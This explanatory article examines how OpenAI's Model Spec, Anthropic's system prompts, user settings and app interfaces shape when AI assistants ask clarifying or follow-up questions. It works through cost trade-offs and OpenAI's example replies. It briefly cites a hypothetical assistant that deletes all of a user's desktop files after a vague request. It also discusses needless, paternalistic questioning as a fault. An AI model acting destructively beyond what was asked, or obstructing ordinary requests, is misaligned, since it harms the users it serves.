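# How AI developers' written rules govern clarifying and follow-up questions

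## The kinds of question an assistant asks, and what controls them

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude often ask users questions. They ask some because a request is unclear, and others after answering, to offer more work or invite the user to keep talking. Both companies try to control these habits with written instructions. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes instructions that Claude receives in its consumer apps. Users can add standing instructions too. These texts take effect at different times and carry different weight, and the models do not always follow them.

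### Four questions and a button

Suppose someone types "help me plan a 30th birthday party" and the assistant replies:

> Are you expecting closer to ten guests or fifty? I'll assume about twenty for now. You could book a private room at a restaurant for a Saturday evening, send the invitations six weeks ahead, and ask two friends to give short toasts. Does this plan work for you? Do you want me to turn it into a checklist with dates? What's the best birthday party you've ever been to?

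Beneath the reply, the app shows a small button with the words "Suggest party themes".

The question about guests is a *clarifying question*, one the assistant asks because it lacks information it needs to do the task well. A dinner for ten and a party for fifty need different rooms. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives a more serious example of the harm a missing detail can cause, in which a user asks the assistant to clean up a desktop and the assistant deletes all the files.

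The last three questions are *follow-up questions*. The term covers any question or offer placed after the answer, even without a question mark, so "I can also draft the invitation" would count. "Does this plan work for you?" is a *satisfaction check*, which asks for feedback. "Want me to turn it into a checklist with dates?" is a *closing offer*, which proposes further work. The question about the best party is a *conversational question*, which asks about the user's experience, tastes or thoughts. The button is a *suggestion button*, a clickable next prompt that the app shows outside the text of the reply.

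### Telling a clarifying question from a follow-up

The user's answer to a clarifying question changes the right response to the present request. An assistant helping to plan an event, for example, might ask how many people are coming, because a private room is probably a mistake for fifty. A follow-up question concerns what happens next, such as whether the user would like a checklist, and the user can ignore it without making the plan any worse.

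A satisfaction check is still a satisfaction check even though the reply may change the answer, because what matters is what the assistant needs to know. If the assistant asks whether the plan works, the user might say, "No, there will be fifty of us." The assistant did not ask for the number of guests or name anything else it lacked. The user happened to supply a useful fact, which can happen with almost any question.

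In a harder case, a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Rochester. The assistant gives the forecast for Rochester, New York, and adds, "Let me know if you meant a different Rochester", since there is also one in Minnesota and one in Kent, England. That sentence is both a follow-up, which is defined by its position after the answer, and a clarifying question, which is defined by its purpose. It checks which Rochester the user meant, and if the user meant the one in Minnesota, the assistant has to replace the forecast.

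The rule "never end with a question" would allow the Rochester sentence only because it has no question mark. The rule "add nothing after the answer" would remove it, and a user in Minnesota may then dress for the wrong weather. A rule based on what a sentence is for would keep it and still remove the offer of a checklist.

### Five things that shape whether a question appears

| Control | Who writes or makes it | When it acts | Can the user see it? |
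|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's developer | Before release | Only its results |
| Model specification | The model's developer | Before release, through training and testing | Yes, if the developer publishes it |
| System prompt | The company that runs the app | Each time the model replies | Sometimes, and often only in part |
| Custom instructions | The user | Each time the model replies, in every conversation | Yes |
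| App interface | The app's designers | On the screen, around the reply | Yes |

Training can produce a *trained habit*, a behaviour that the model shows by default with no instruction asking for it. A small experiment by the programmer Simon Willison gives a likely example. Anthropic's instructions for its model Claude Fable 5.1 included a sample exchange in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog on it, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and makes a banner with a skateboarding axolotl instead. The sample reply ends there. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, sent Claude the same request. Claude repeated the sample almost word for word and drew the banner, but then added "Want me to swap in his name or age" and offered to change the colours. Nothing in the sample calls for these offers, so they probably came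 from training. However, Claude also receives instructions that Anthropic does not publish, and one of those could be responsible.

A *model specification* is a developer's published document on how its models should behave, which the developer uses as a target for training and testing. OpenAI wrote its Model Spec largely as instructions to the model, but the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and names humans as its primary audience. OpenAI uses the document mainly to develop its models, not for them to consult before each reply. Staff write down the behaviour they want, train models towards it and test how close the models have come. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and dozens of people have contributed text.

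A rule in the Model Spec may not yet affect the model someone is using. OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behaviour somewhere between the present and three months ahead, and gives several reasons why models fall short of it. Training can lag behind a new version of the text. It can also accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug. No training process covers every situation, and a model can learn the right behaviour for the wrong reason and then fail in a new situation. The document can still help a user who is tired of closing offers to tell whether OpenAI intends them or regards them as a fault, but the user needs the current version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger one on 29 October.

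A *system prompt* is text that the developer places before the conversation and that the model reads each time it replies. Its main difference from a model specification is that a new line can take effect in the next conversation without further training, whereas a new line in a specification takes effect only after the developer trains the model on it. Anthropic, for instance, published one system prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and a revised one for the same model in January 2026, as Willison noted.

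Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, dated 9 November 2026, for example, runs to several thousand words on products, safety, tone and other subjects, and only a very small part of it covers asking questions. Claude may also follow those lines less closely as a conversation gets longer. In its October 2025 prompts, Anthropic warned that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations", and provided for a reminder that the company can attach to the end of a user's message. The November 2026 prompt still provides for one.

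According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index page for the published texts, these prompts apply to the claude.ai website and the Claude apps for iOS and Android, and updates to them do not apply to the Claude API, through which other companies' software calls the model. A shop that builds a customer-service bot through the API therefore gets the trained model without Anthropic's lines about questions, and has to write its own if it wants any. This also gives a rough way to tell two of the controls apart, because a closing offer that appears through the API with no system prompt cannot come from the claude.ai prompt.

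Sometimes only software reads the reply. OpenAI notes that a model called through the API cannot determine whether there is an end user, and that many applications need output in a precise format. In these cases, a question such as "Want me to turn it into a checklist?" goes to a program that cannot answer it and may fail because of the extra sentence.

Even where a company publishes its prompts, users see only part of what the model reads. Willison found that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. He also asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a feature that its published prompt no longer mentioned. The reply described the feature's rules in detail and attributed them to extra blocks of text that Anthropic adds depending on which tools are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence taken alone,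 but the detailed rules must have come from somewhere. OpenAI says that users "may not be aware of any developer or system messages".

*Custom instructions* are text that a user writes in settings and the app adds to every conversation. A typical one is "Don't end replies with a question". Claude's apps have a similar field called "user preferences". OpenAI classes custom instructions as a product feature, and the Model Spec covers only the model, not the rest of the product.

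The same division applies to the app's interface. A suggestion button is not part of the reply, so an instruction about how to write replies won't necessarily remove it. The interface can also replace a follow-up question. Beneath each of Claude's replies is a thumbs-down button that sends feedback to Anthropic, and in its October 2025 prompts Anthropic told Claude to point dissatisfied users to it. The button collects some of the feedback Claude could get by asking whether the user is satisfied, without giving the user a question to read.

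### Why a guideline yields to context

Several of these controls can conflict. A user may forbid follow-up questions in an app whose maker has asked for them. OpenAI's method for settling such conflicts is to give every instruction a level of authority, whether it stands in the Model Spec or arrives during a conversation. The October 2025 version has five levels, from strongest to weakest:

- **Root**: rules that come only from the Model Spec and that nobody can override. Most are prohibitions aimed at grave harm.
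- **System**: rules from OpenAI, which the company can vary by product or by the user's age.
- **Developer**: instructions from a company that builds on OpenAI's models.
- **User**: instructions from the person in the conversation.
- **Guideline**: defaults in the Model Spec that context alone can override.

The Model Spec also contains default rules at the developer and user levels, which apply until someone with enough authority changes them.

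A party-supply shop might tell its chatbot, which runs on an OpenAI model, to end each reply by asking whether it solved the customer's problem. If a customer tells the model to stop asking, the shop's instruction prevails based on rank alone, because developers outrank users. If the shop has given no such instruction, the model follows the customer's request. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one prevails, so a user whose custom instructions rule out follow-up questions can still ask for a history quiz with a new question after every answer.

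Guidelines can also give way when nobody has explicitly said what they want. OpenAI allows a model to set a guideline aside because of contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history. In its example, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. The user has not mentioned swearing, but the request makes little sense without it, so the guideline against swearing no longer applies. Only an explicit instruction can change a user-level default. OpenAI puts truthfulness and objectivity at that level because these "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". It gives tone and style as examples of guidelines, and a rule on how to end a reply is similar to those.

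OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at the guideline level, to leave users in charge and avoid paternalism. It still writes these rules down because a model that had to work out each default from broad principles would be less predictable. But compliance with a guideline is hard to check. Suppose a guideline discourages needless closing questions, and two people are planning parties with the assistant's help. One has been joking with it for ten minutes about turning thirty, and the other sends four-word requests. The assistant might fairly ask the first person about the best party they ever went to, and ask the second nothing. Someone who saw only the assistant's last reply to the first person could not tell whether it had broken the guideline or read the mood correctly.

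The October 2026 version keeps this arrangement. The blogger Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, with guidelines still weak defaults that context can override. However, a preference that the model has only inferred never overrides an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one, according to the German trade site KIberblick's report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). For example, if a user has written "no follow-up questions", the model may not ask one even if the user seemed chatty last week.

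OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules in that version, and KIberblick reports that style is now meant to depend more on users' preferences. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the remaining rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. With fewer written rules on style, a user who gives no instruction and few cues probably gets the ending that training has made most likely.

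## Questions before the answer: when the rules say to ask and when to guess

A clarifying question can prevent a useless answer, but it also makes the user wait. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes a guideline on considering uncertainty, stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions. Under it, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, and look for the missing fact before asking the user. Unless a mistake would be serious, it should usually attempt the task and tell the user what would improve the result.

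Someone who asks for a packing list for a week in Norway in March should therefore get one, perhaps with a note that the list could be more exact if they say whether they plan to ski. If they mentioned skiing three messages earlier, the model should take that into account without asking.

OpenAI also tells the model to avoid trivial clarifying questions. That instruction is in a different part of the document, under "Assume best intentions", which is mostly about not judging users or refusing them without good reason. The placement makes sense because a needless question can feel a little like a refusal. Someone who asks for a packing list and gets "What size is your suitcase?" still doesn't have a list.

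### Putting numbers on the trade-off

Let *p* be the chance that the model guesses wrong, *C* what a wrong guess costs the user, and *Q* what it costs the user to deal with a question. The model should ask when

*p* × *C* > *Q*

This is a reading of OpenAI's prose. The Model Spec contains no such formula and puts no numbers on any of these costs.

Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe without mentioning how many people will eat, and the model assumes four. If there is a 30% chance that four is wrong, and the user would need 20 seconds to correct it and find the new quantities, guessing takes an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 seconds of the user's time. A question would take 15 seconds to read and answer, so the model should guess.

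Now suppose the user tells an assistant that can send messages, "Tell Sam I can't stand the new boss", and the address book has two Sams. The assistant is 95% sure which one the user means, but if it picks the wrong one, the user will spend an hour repairing the damage. A 5% chance of losing an hour is an expected loss of 180 seconds, twelve times the 15 seconds it takes to ask. The assistant should ask, even though it is much surer about Sam than it was about the pancakes.

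Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess is greater than *Q* divided by *C*. For the pancakes, that threshold is 15/20, or 75%, so the model should guess unless it is very likely to be wrong. For the message, it is 15/3,600, or about 0.4%, so the model should ask unless it is more than 99.6% sure which Sam is the right one.

The rest of OpenAI's guideline fits this account well. Looking for the missing fact lowers *p*. Stating the assumption lowers *C*, because a user who reads "serves four" at the top of a recipe can object before measuring out the flour. This only works if the user can still object in time. OpenAI warns that some actions are "difficult or impossible to reverse", and gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples. Telling the user that the assistant assumed they meant Sam from work does not help them much once the email has been sent.

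A weakness of this rule is that the model has to estimate *p* itself. Suppose it puts the chance of picking the wrong Sam at 0.1% when the true chance is 5%. Its calculation gives 3.6 seconds, so it sends the message without asking. It has followed the rule correctly, but with a bad estimate. Researchers have trained models to ask better clarifying questions, but a written guideline can't supply the estimate.

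### Does one rule explain OpenAI's examples?

OpenAI illustrates the guideline with four requests. When a user wants help writing a Valentine's card, the model should ask about the person it is for. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should guess which Rochester the user means and state that guess. When a user asks for the Giants' roster, it should ask whether they mean the San Francisco baseball team or the New York football team, unless it remembers something about the user that makes this clear. When a program sends code to be translated from one language to another, the model should just translate it.

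These four rules may be less separate than they first look. The following table uses invented figures to test whether plausible values lead to OpenAI's answers.

| Request | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Average cost of guessing | Cost of asking | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valentine's card | 90% | 20 seconds | 18 seconds | 15 seconds | Ask |
| Colleges in Rochester | 20% | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | Guess and say so |
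| Giants' roster, nothing known about the user | 50% | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | Ask |
| Giants' roster, user known to follow baseball | 5% | 20 seconds | 1 second | 5 seconds | Answer |
| Code translation for a program | 20% | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | The job fails | Translate |

The examples fit the formula, although someone free to choose the numbers can make it fit almost anything. The Giants example is better evidence than the others because only *p* changes. The request, the harm from a wrong roster and the inconvenience of the question stay the same. Once the model has evidence that the user follows baseball, *p* drops and the right response changes from asking to answering. A separate rule such as "ask about sports teams" would not explain that change.

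"Rochester" and "the Giants" can each refer to more than one thing, but OpenAI wants different replies. This is likely because a guess about Rochester is safer. Rochester, New York, is by far the largest city of that name, so most people who ask about colleges in Rochester probably mean that one. Neither Giants team is such an obvious choice. A wrong guess also matters less when the answer is a single line about colleges than when it is a list of 53 football players.

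In the code example, the default is not to ask, because a program can't answer and a stray question inside the translated file will cause an error. But a developer who knows that a person will read the output can tell the model to ask when it is unsure.

A model that uses memory to settle the Giants question can still guess wrong. According to KIberblick, in the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model to weigh how useful remembered context is against the risk that it is outdated or misread. The model should also keep what the user has said separate from what it has inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. Someone who asked about a New York Giants game last year might live in New York and watch every game, or might have been settling a bet for a colleague. If the model has only that question to go on, *p* is still fairly high, so it should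 probably ask, or at least name the team it has assumed.

### Two replies to a request for a Valentine's card

By contrast, Anthropic tells Claude in its system prompt to do its best to address a query, even an ambiguous one, before asking for clarification. Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid asking more than one question per reply, though the wording of this limit has changed over time.

For most ambiguous requests, the two companies' rules lead to nearly the same reply. Both models should answer the Rochester question for New York and mention the assumption. The rules lead to different replies to the card request. If ChatGPT follows OpenAI's example, it asks who the card is for before writing it, and perhaps also how long the two have been together and whether the tone should be romantic or funny. If Claude follows Anthropic's rule, it writes something that would suit most couples, such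 as "Happy Valentine's Day to my favourite person. Every year with you is better than the last." Then it may ask one question, probably about the recipient.

Claude's draft is wrong for anyone on a third date. But it takes about ten seconds to read, and it may help a user who has no idea what to write, since people often find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to describe what they want. The user can also ignore the question and use the draft. ChatGPT's reply is better for someone who wants a personal card and would skip a generic verse. That user has to describe the relationship anyway, so being asked at once adds very little work.

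The card was also the closest call of the five in the table, at 18 seconds for guessing and 15 for asking. If a bad draft wastes ten seconds instead of twenty, the figure for guessing drops to 9, and the model should write the draft. So the two companies can agree on the trade-off and still disagree about the card, because they differ about how much a generic valentine is worth.

OpenAI's example is also somewhat inconsistent with its own general advice, which is usually to attempt the task and tell the user what would improve the result. A model following that advice would write a valentine and mention that details would make it better, much like Claude's reply. OpenAI presumably thinks a valentine that could be for anyone fails at the task altogether, unlike a packing list without ski gloves.

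The same difference might show up when a user asks about the Giants. Claude could give both teams' rosters, or choose one team and then check, while OpenAI's example has the model ask first. In either company's app, the user can prevent this difference with a few words. If the request is "Quick valentine for my wife, anything will do," both models should simply write one, because the user has named the recipient and made it clear that a generic message is fine.

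### From a switch to a judgement

OpenAI now lets the model decide whether to ask or guess, but its first draft of the Model Spec, dated 8 May 2024, tied the choice to a setting called "interactive", which was on by default. With the setting on, the model was to use a chatty style and ask clarifying questions, "rather than guessing, when the user's task or query is markedly ...". With it off, the model was to produce exactly the requested output, in the requested format, even if the request was somewhat ambiguous.

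The application controlled the setting, so the model did not have to work out whether a person was reading. This helped because a model called by other companies' software often can't tell. But the setting grouped largely unrelated behaviours, including follow-up questions and the formatting of code. A developer who turned it off to get bare code also turned off clarifying questions, and needed a further instruction to bring them back.

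A setting with only "on" and "off" is also too coarse for some situations. An assistant working on a spreadsheet while its user is at lunch can ask a question, but may wait an hour for the answer. Under the formula, it should still ask if a wrong guess would ruin the spreadsheet, but should guess the colour of the headings. "On" would encourage it to ask about anything markedly unclear, while "off" would discourage it from asking at all.

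By February 2025 OpenAI had rewritten the rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, lists the new version at the guideline level as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". In the same version of the spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions" about what the user wants. By October 2025 OpenAI had dropped the interactive setting from the list of settings it said it was building, leaving only a limit on the length of replies.

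The default changed along with the mechanism. In 2024, the model was supposed to ask a question when a request in a live chat was markedly unclear. Since then, it has usually been expected to attempt the request, and it needs some reason to ask first. The titles of the 2024 draft's examples reflect the older approach. For an ambiguous request from a user, they mention a clarifying question or a comprehensive answer, but none mentions guessing and stating the assumption, as the model should now do about Rochester.

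OpenAI may have changed the rule because its models got better at guessing. If *p* falls and nothing else changes, the model should ask less often. OpenAI does revise its rules as models improve. In August 2026, according to its release notes, it removed outdated guidance written for models that predated reasoning models. That doesn't establish why it changed this rule, and complaints about needless questions could also be the reason.

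The October 2026 version keeps the general approach. KIberblick reports that in unclear, sensitive or expensive cases, the model should state its assumption or ask. Mowshowitz describes another option, covering the possible readings of an ambiguous request in a single answer where feasible. For the Giants, this would mean giving both rosters. This approach brings *p* close to zero without a question, but the user has to read a longer reply, and it is impractical with ten possible readings.

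Mowshowitz also reports that the model should check with the user, even if it understands the request perfectly well, when it expects that the user might not stand by the request after some thought or when it has found a new opportunity the user might want to take. OpenAI's example of a decision that someone may regret is sending an angry email. "Do you want to send this now, or look at it again tomorrow?" is still a clarifying question in the sense that the answer changes what the model should do. But here the model is unsure whether the user really wants the task done, rather than missing a fact about the task, such as a name or a number.

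This risks paternalism, as OpenAI acknowledges. The model may help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In practice, much will depend on how often the model predicts that users will regret a request. Some angry emails are justified, and a user who has already thought about one for a week will not want to be asked to wait.

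The rules forbid some guesses, however confident the model is. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users and developers can tell the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want a slanted answer merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. If a user seems to dislike a politician, the model should still describe the politician's record objectively until the user asks for something else.

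### When the model acts for the user

Choosing between asking and guessing is harder for an agent than for an assistant that only writes. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser or an email account, and it makes many small guesses along the way. If it makes 50 independent guesses and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 64%. Asking about all 50 would take the user more than twelve minutes at 15 seconds each, and much longer if the agent has to stop and wait each time.

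OpenAI wants the agent to fill in most missing details itself while keeping control of side effects, according to the company's March 2026 account of the Model Spec. It had added principles for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025. The agent and the user agree, explicitly or implicitly, on what the agent may do and spend, and the agent prefers actions it can undo. Most of the 50 guesses then do little harm if they are wrong, so the agent can save its questions for the few that could do more.

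KIberblick gives an example from the October 2026 text, in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed. If there is a 1% chance that the new details come from a fraudster, paying a $2,000 bill without asking loses $20 on average, which is a lot to risk to save the user a 15-second question. Almost anyone would ask in this case, though. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A harder case would be a regular supplier's bill that is 15% higher than last month's.

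Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI moved its principle on side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level. Users can therefore relax it explicitly, for example by telling an agent to clear out a folder of old downloads without checking each file.

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can decide when the model should ask and when it should guess, and OpenAI's advice to them varies with the task. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5, published in August 2025, includes a sample instruction for agents that should work without interruption. Under this instruction, the model should act on the most reasonable assumption instead of asking the user to confirm or clarify it, and record the assumption for the user to read afterwards. The guide also recommends different thresholds for different tools. In a shopping app, the model should check with the user about a payment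 if it is even slightly uncertain, but about a search only if it is very uncertain.

The same *Q*/*C* calculation applies here. If a wrong payment means the user spends an hour on the phone to the bank, the threshold is about 0.4%, as it was for the message to Sam. If a useless search wastes two seconds, the threshold is 15/2, or 750%. Uncertainty can't exceed 100%, so the model should never ask in that case.

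The later guide for GPT-5.2 has a gentler sample for ambiguous questions, in which the model points out the ambiguity and then either asks one to three precise questions or gives two or three plausible interpretations with their assumptions labelled. A developer who uses this sample would allow up to three questions where Anthropic prefers one. Because developer instructions outrank guidelines, either sample would override the Model Spec's default in that developer's app.

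Instead of stopping to ask a question, a model can also show its guess and let the user correct it. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 Thinking could show a plan when it starts work, so that users could redirect it partway through "without additional turns". If the plan begins with "Find flights from Heathrow", the user needs to reply only if that's wrong, for example because they live in Manchester.

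## What OpenAI's Model Spec says about questions after the answer

OpenAI often wants the assistant to ask or offer something after it has answered, even though it usually needs nothing more from the user by then. One guideline in the Model Spec encourages follow-up questions, a separate rule limits them, and many of the sample replies end with one.

The Model Spec quotations below come from the 27 October 2025 version. OpenAI removed most of the spec's detailed style rules a year later, so some of these passages may no longer apply. But OpenAI probably developed many of the models it released in between while those rules were in place.

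### Encouraged in chat, if they have a purpose

One guideline in the Model Spec covers the difference between chatting with a person and producing output for a program. In it, OpenAI encourages three behaviours "if and only if" the assistant is in an interactive setting: clarifying questions, code in separate blocks, and follow-up questions. It describes follow-up questions as "asking the user if their problem was solved" or whether they would like more detail. Suppose a user asks why a cake sank in the middle, and the assistant explains that they opened the oven too early. The description fits both a satisfaction check, such as "Did that help?", and a closing offer, such as "Shall I go into oven temperatures?"

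The model should assume it is in an interactive setting unless a developer or user signals otherwise, for example by asking for "just the code". OpenAI's encouragement of follow-ups in interactive settings therefore applies to ordinary chat. The guideline doesn't specify how often the model should ask, so a model could arguably follow it by asking after every answer or after only one in ten.

The Model Spec's section "Have conversational sense" says the assistant should ask relevant, specific questions that help it tailor the conversation to the user's interests and goals, "not merely to keep the conversation going". After an answer about baking a cake, "Do you have a fan oven?" would meet this standard because the assistant could then suggest a better temperature, but "What's your favourite cake?" probably would not.

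However, a reader can't tell from a reply why the model asked a question, and almost any question could turn out to be useful. Asking about the user's favourite cake, for example, might help the assistant suggest a recipe next week. The word "merely" also allows a slightly useful question that greatly prolongs the chat.

The two passages have different levels of authority. The encouragement is a guideline, which context alone can override, while the restraint is a user-level rule, which only an explicit instruction can override, such as "Keep me talking, I mustn't fall asleep on this train". OpenAI promises that customization and personalization in ChatGPT will never override anything above the guideline level. A chatty preset personality may therefore make more closing offers, but it shouldn't ask questions just to prolong the chat. A user can turn off both kinds by writing "no follow-up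 questions", since an explicit instruction is enough at either level.

### Thanks and goodbye

OpenAI rejects a closing question in one example and approves almost the same question in another. In the first, the user writes "That makes a lot of sense, thank you. Talk to you later!" The assistant should say goodbye. If it instead asks whether it can help with anything else, OpenAI labels the response "Oblivious to user intent". In the second, the user writes only "That makes a lot of sense, thank you." Here OpenAI approves of the assistant asking "Anything else I can help you with?"

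OpenAI tells the model not to assume that a user who says thanks is ending the conversation, because people often thank an assistant in the middle of a task. It also tells the model not to end the conversation before the user does, for instance by closing a reply with "Enjoy!"

"Anything else I can help you with?" is still an odd question to approve in this section, because it isn't specific to anything the user has said and mainly serves to keep the conversation going. OpenAI may see a difference between letting a user continue and pressing them to. Or the example may be meant to discourage ending conversations too early, since the reply it rejects is "Talk to you later!" The example doesn't include a plain "No problem", which would let the user continue without asking them anything, so it's unclear whether OpenAI would approve that reply. Users who are tired of follow-ups would probably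 prefer it.

### Good questions and bad ones

Most of the other text examples compare two endings. The table lists five of these examples, with the fault OpenAI names in each failing reply.

| What the user brings up | Ending that passes | Ending that fails | Fault named |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's pizza-making party | "Are you making the pizzas from scratch?" | "Is there a particular kind of pizza you enjoy?" | Ignores the context |
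| Small, quick birds that are hard to identify | "Have you seen them mostly near trees, bushes, or feeders?" | "Let me know if there are other birds you'd like help identifying!" | Transactional |
| How apps agree on an encryption key | "Have you ever peeked at network traffic with a tool like Wireshark?" | "Would you like me to outline the steps?" | Dry tone |
| Why planets keep circling the sun | A question about what else in astronomy the user has been wondering about | "Would you like me to explain the science behind this process more clearly?" | Accurate but detached |
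| Dreading Monday | "Anything in your week that you're actually kind of excited about?" | "Anything fun coming up this week?" | Hyperbole |

The pizza example is the most useful because the two replies are otherwise similar and OpenAI's complaint is about the question itself. In the preferred reply, the assistant asks whether the guests are making the dough from scratch, which is specific to tonight's party. OpenAI objects to the question about which pizza the user enjoys, which the assistant could ask anyone at any time.

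In the birdwatching example, the question in the passing reply also helps identify the birds, because goldfinches often visit feeders and most warblers rarely do. Like the sentence about the other Rochester, it is placed as a follow-up question but serves as a clarifying one. One failing reply offers help with other birds when the user still doesn't know what these ones are. Another asks how high the birds were, whether they made any sounds and whether the user has tried an identification app. OpenAI calls that reply overeager, although at least two of its questions would help.

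The encryption and planet examples are limited evidence that OpenAI prefers a curious question to an offer beginning "Would you like me to", because the failing replies that make this offer are also flat in tone, and tone is the fault OpenAI names. Each example has a second failing reply that asks a curious question in gushing language, in one case about the "mysterious beauty of prime numbers". All six replies contain a question in their last two sentences, so the presence of a question can't explain why OpenAI passes some and fails others.

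The Monday example shows this even more clearly. The passing reply and one of the failing replies ask nearly the same question, and the failing reply's fault is the overexcited advice before it. Showing what OpenAI thinks of closing offers in general would require the same answer with two different endings, but the encryption and planet examples change the answer as well.

The two failing offers propose work the assistant could have done already. If it can explain the planets' orbits "more clearly", it should have done so the first time. A closing offer can therefore be a sign that the answer was too thin.

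The Model Spec allows other closing offers. When a user has trouble drawing faces, the assistant gives several paragraphs of advice and then says it would be happy to think through some exercises. When it declines to reproduce a song's lyrics, it may ask whether the user would like an analysis of the themes. When it refuses to help forge a doctor's signature on an insurance claim, it describes legitimate ways to speed up the claim and ends with "Would you like more information on any of these options?" The phrase "would you like" is therefore acceptable in itself. An offer is more useful after a refusal, because the user has not yet received what they asked for.

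In one example the Model Spec approves, the assistant suggests three names for a podcast on Las Vegas real estate, then checks whether the user is satisfied by asking "Do any of these resonate with you?" The choice depends on the user's taste, so the assistant has a reason to ask. In another example, it writes three tweets announcing a bakery sale and asks whether the user would like to include anything about the brand. The user mentions free shipping on orders over $80, and the assistant adds it to one of the tweets. That second reply ends without a question, presumably because the user now has what they need.

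### Why the strictest rule is only for voice

OpenAI has a stricter rule for voice conversations. When the request is "a clear, discrete question", the model should "typically" just answer it, without a follow-up. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how similar humans and chimpanzees are. In the good reply, the model says that they share about 98–99% of their DNA, adds a few similarities and differences, and stops. In the bad reply, it gives a longer version of the same answer and then asks "What do you like best about chimpanzees?", which OpenAI calls an "unhelpful follow-up question".

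Two more failing voice replies also end by asking the user a question. In one, the user asks what the point of an old arcade game was, and the assistant recites its history and asks for the user's memories of it. In the other, the assistant mistakes a pug in a blurry video for a bulldog and asks for the user's favourite breed. None of the passing voice replies ends with a conversational question the assistant came up with. In one of them, a user says they are out walking the dog and talking to a neighbour, and the assistant only says it hopes the dog is having a great day.

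The Model Spec allows closing offers in voice conversations. In one example, a user asks for a detailed explanation of the causes of the First World War, and the assistant gives one and adds, "If you like, I can dive deeper into any of those factors." This offer is a follow-up, though it has no question mark. It doesn't clearly break the rule, because the word "typically" allows exceptions and the user gave an instruction instead of asking a discrete question.

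In another voice example, a user planning a 30th birthday party asks what to consider. The assistant names the venue, guest list, food and decorations, then asks whether the user wants a detailed list or would like to focus on something specific first. The failing reply gives the detailed list straight away, which OpenAI says overloads the user. The passing reply makes more sense in speech than in a text chat, where offering to do what the user has just asked for could be annoying. Spoken at 150 words a minute, a 100-word list takes 40 seconds to hear, and a listener who only cares about the food can't skip ahead.

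OpenAI wants voice replies to fit the turn-taking of spoken conversation, which may explain why the rule against follow-ups appears in its guidance on voice. A reader can skip a question at the end of a reply, but a listener has to answer it, talk over it or leave a silence. The listener also has to hear the question before knowing whether it was useful.

These reasons support a stricter rule in voice, but they don't explain why text has no such rule, since a clear question can be answered just as completely there. Some of OpenAI's text examples follow the voice rule anyway. When a user asks for the capital of France, the assistant says that it is Paris and adds nothing. In the encryption example, the user also asks a clear question, about how two apps can agree on a private key, but the approved reply adds the question about Wireshark, a program that displays network traffic.

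OpenAI may have intended this difference, since the encryption user says a conversation with a friend made them curious, while someone who asks for a capital city may just be filling in a crossword. The difference may also be accidental, since many people wrote the Model Spec and the voice rules are in a separate part.

### Nearly half the model replies end with a question or offer

The chapter "Use appropriate style", which includes the voice rules, contains 48 replies that OpenAI marks as compliant. In 22 of them (46%), at least one of the last two sentences asks the user a question or offers further help.

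| Kind of ending | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational question | 8 | Asking a future law student which schools they are considering |
| Closing offer | 6 | Going deeper into the causes of the First World War |
| Clarifying question | 5 | Asking which cuisines the user prefers before suggesting dinner |
| Greeting or sound check | 3 | "Can you hear me?" |

The count leaves out six borderline cases, such as a rhetorical question about the arcade game and a greeting that the user asked to hear in an Italian accent. Including them would raise the total to 28, or 58%. Seven of the 48 replies break off before the end, and some might have finished with an offer. The share is higher in the text examples (18 of 34) than in the voice examples (4 of 14). None of the 22 is a satisfaction check, although asking whether the problem was solved is the first kind of follow-up that OpenAI encourages.

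A model trained to imitate these replies might end about half of its own with a question or an offer. If the training worked well, the model would also do this in the same kinds of conversation as the examples, where the question about France gets a bare answer and people who talk about their hobbies or their week nearly always get a question back. If the training worked less well, the model might add a question to any friendly reply, even one explaining a tax form.

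By the same rule, about 40% of the 55 failing replies in the chapter also end with a question or an offer, so a model that compared the good replies with the bad ones would learn very little about whether to ask. It could learn more about which questions to ask, but many of the pairs also differ in tone or facts.

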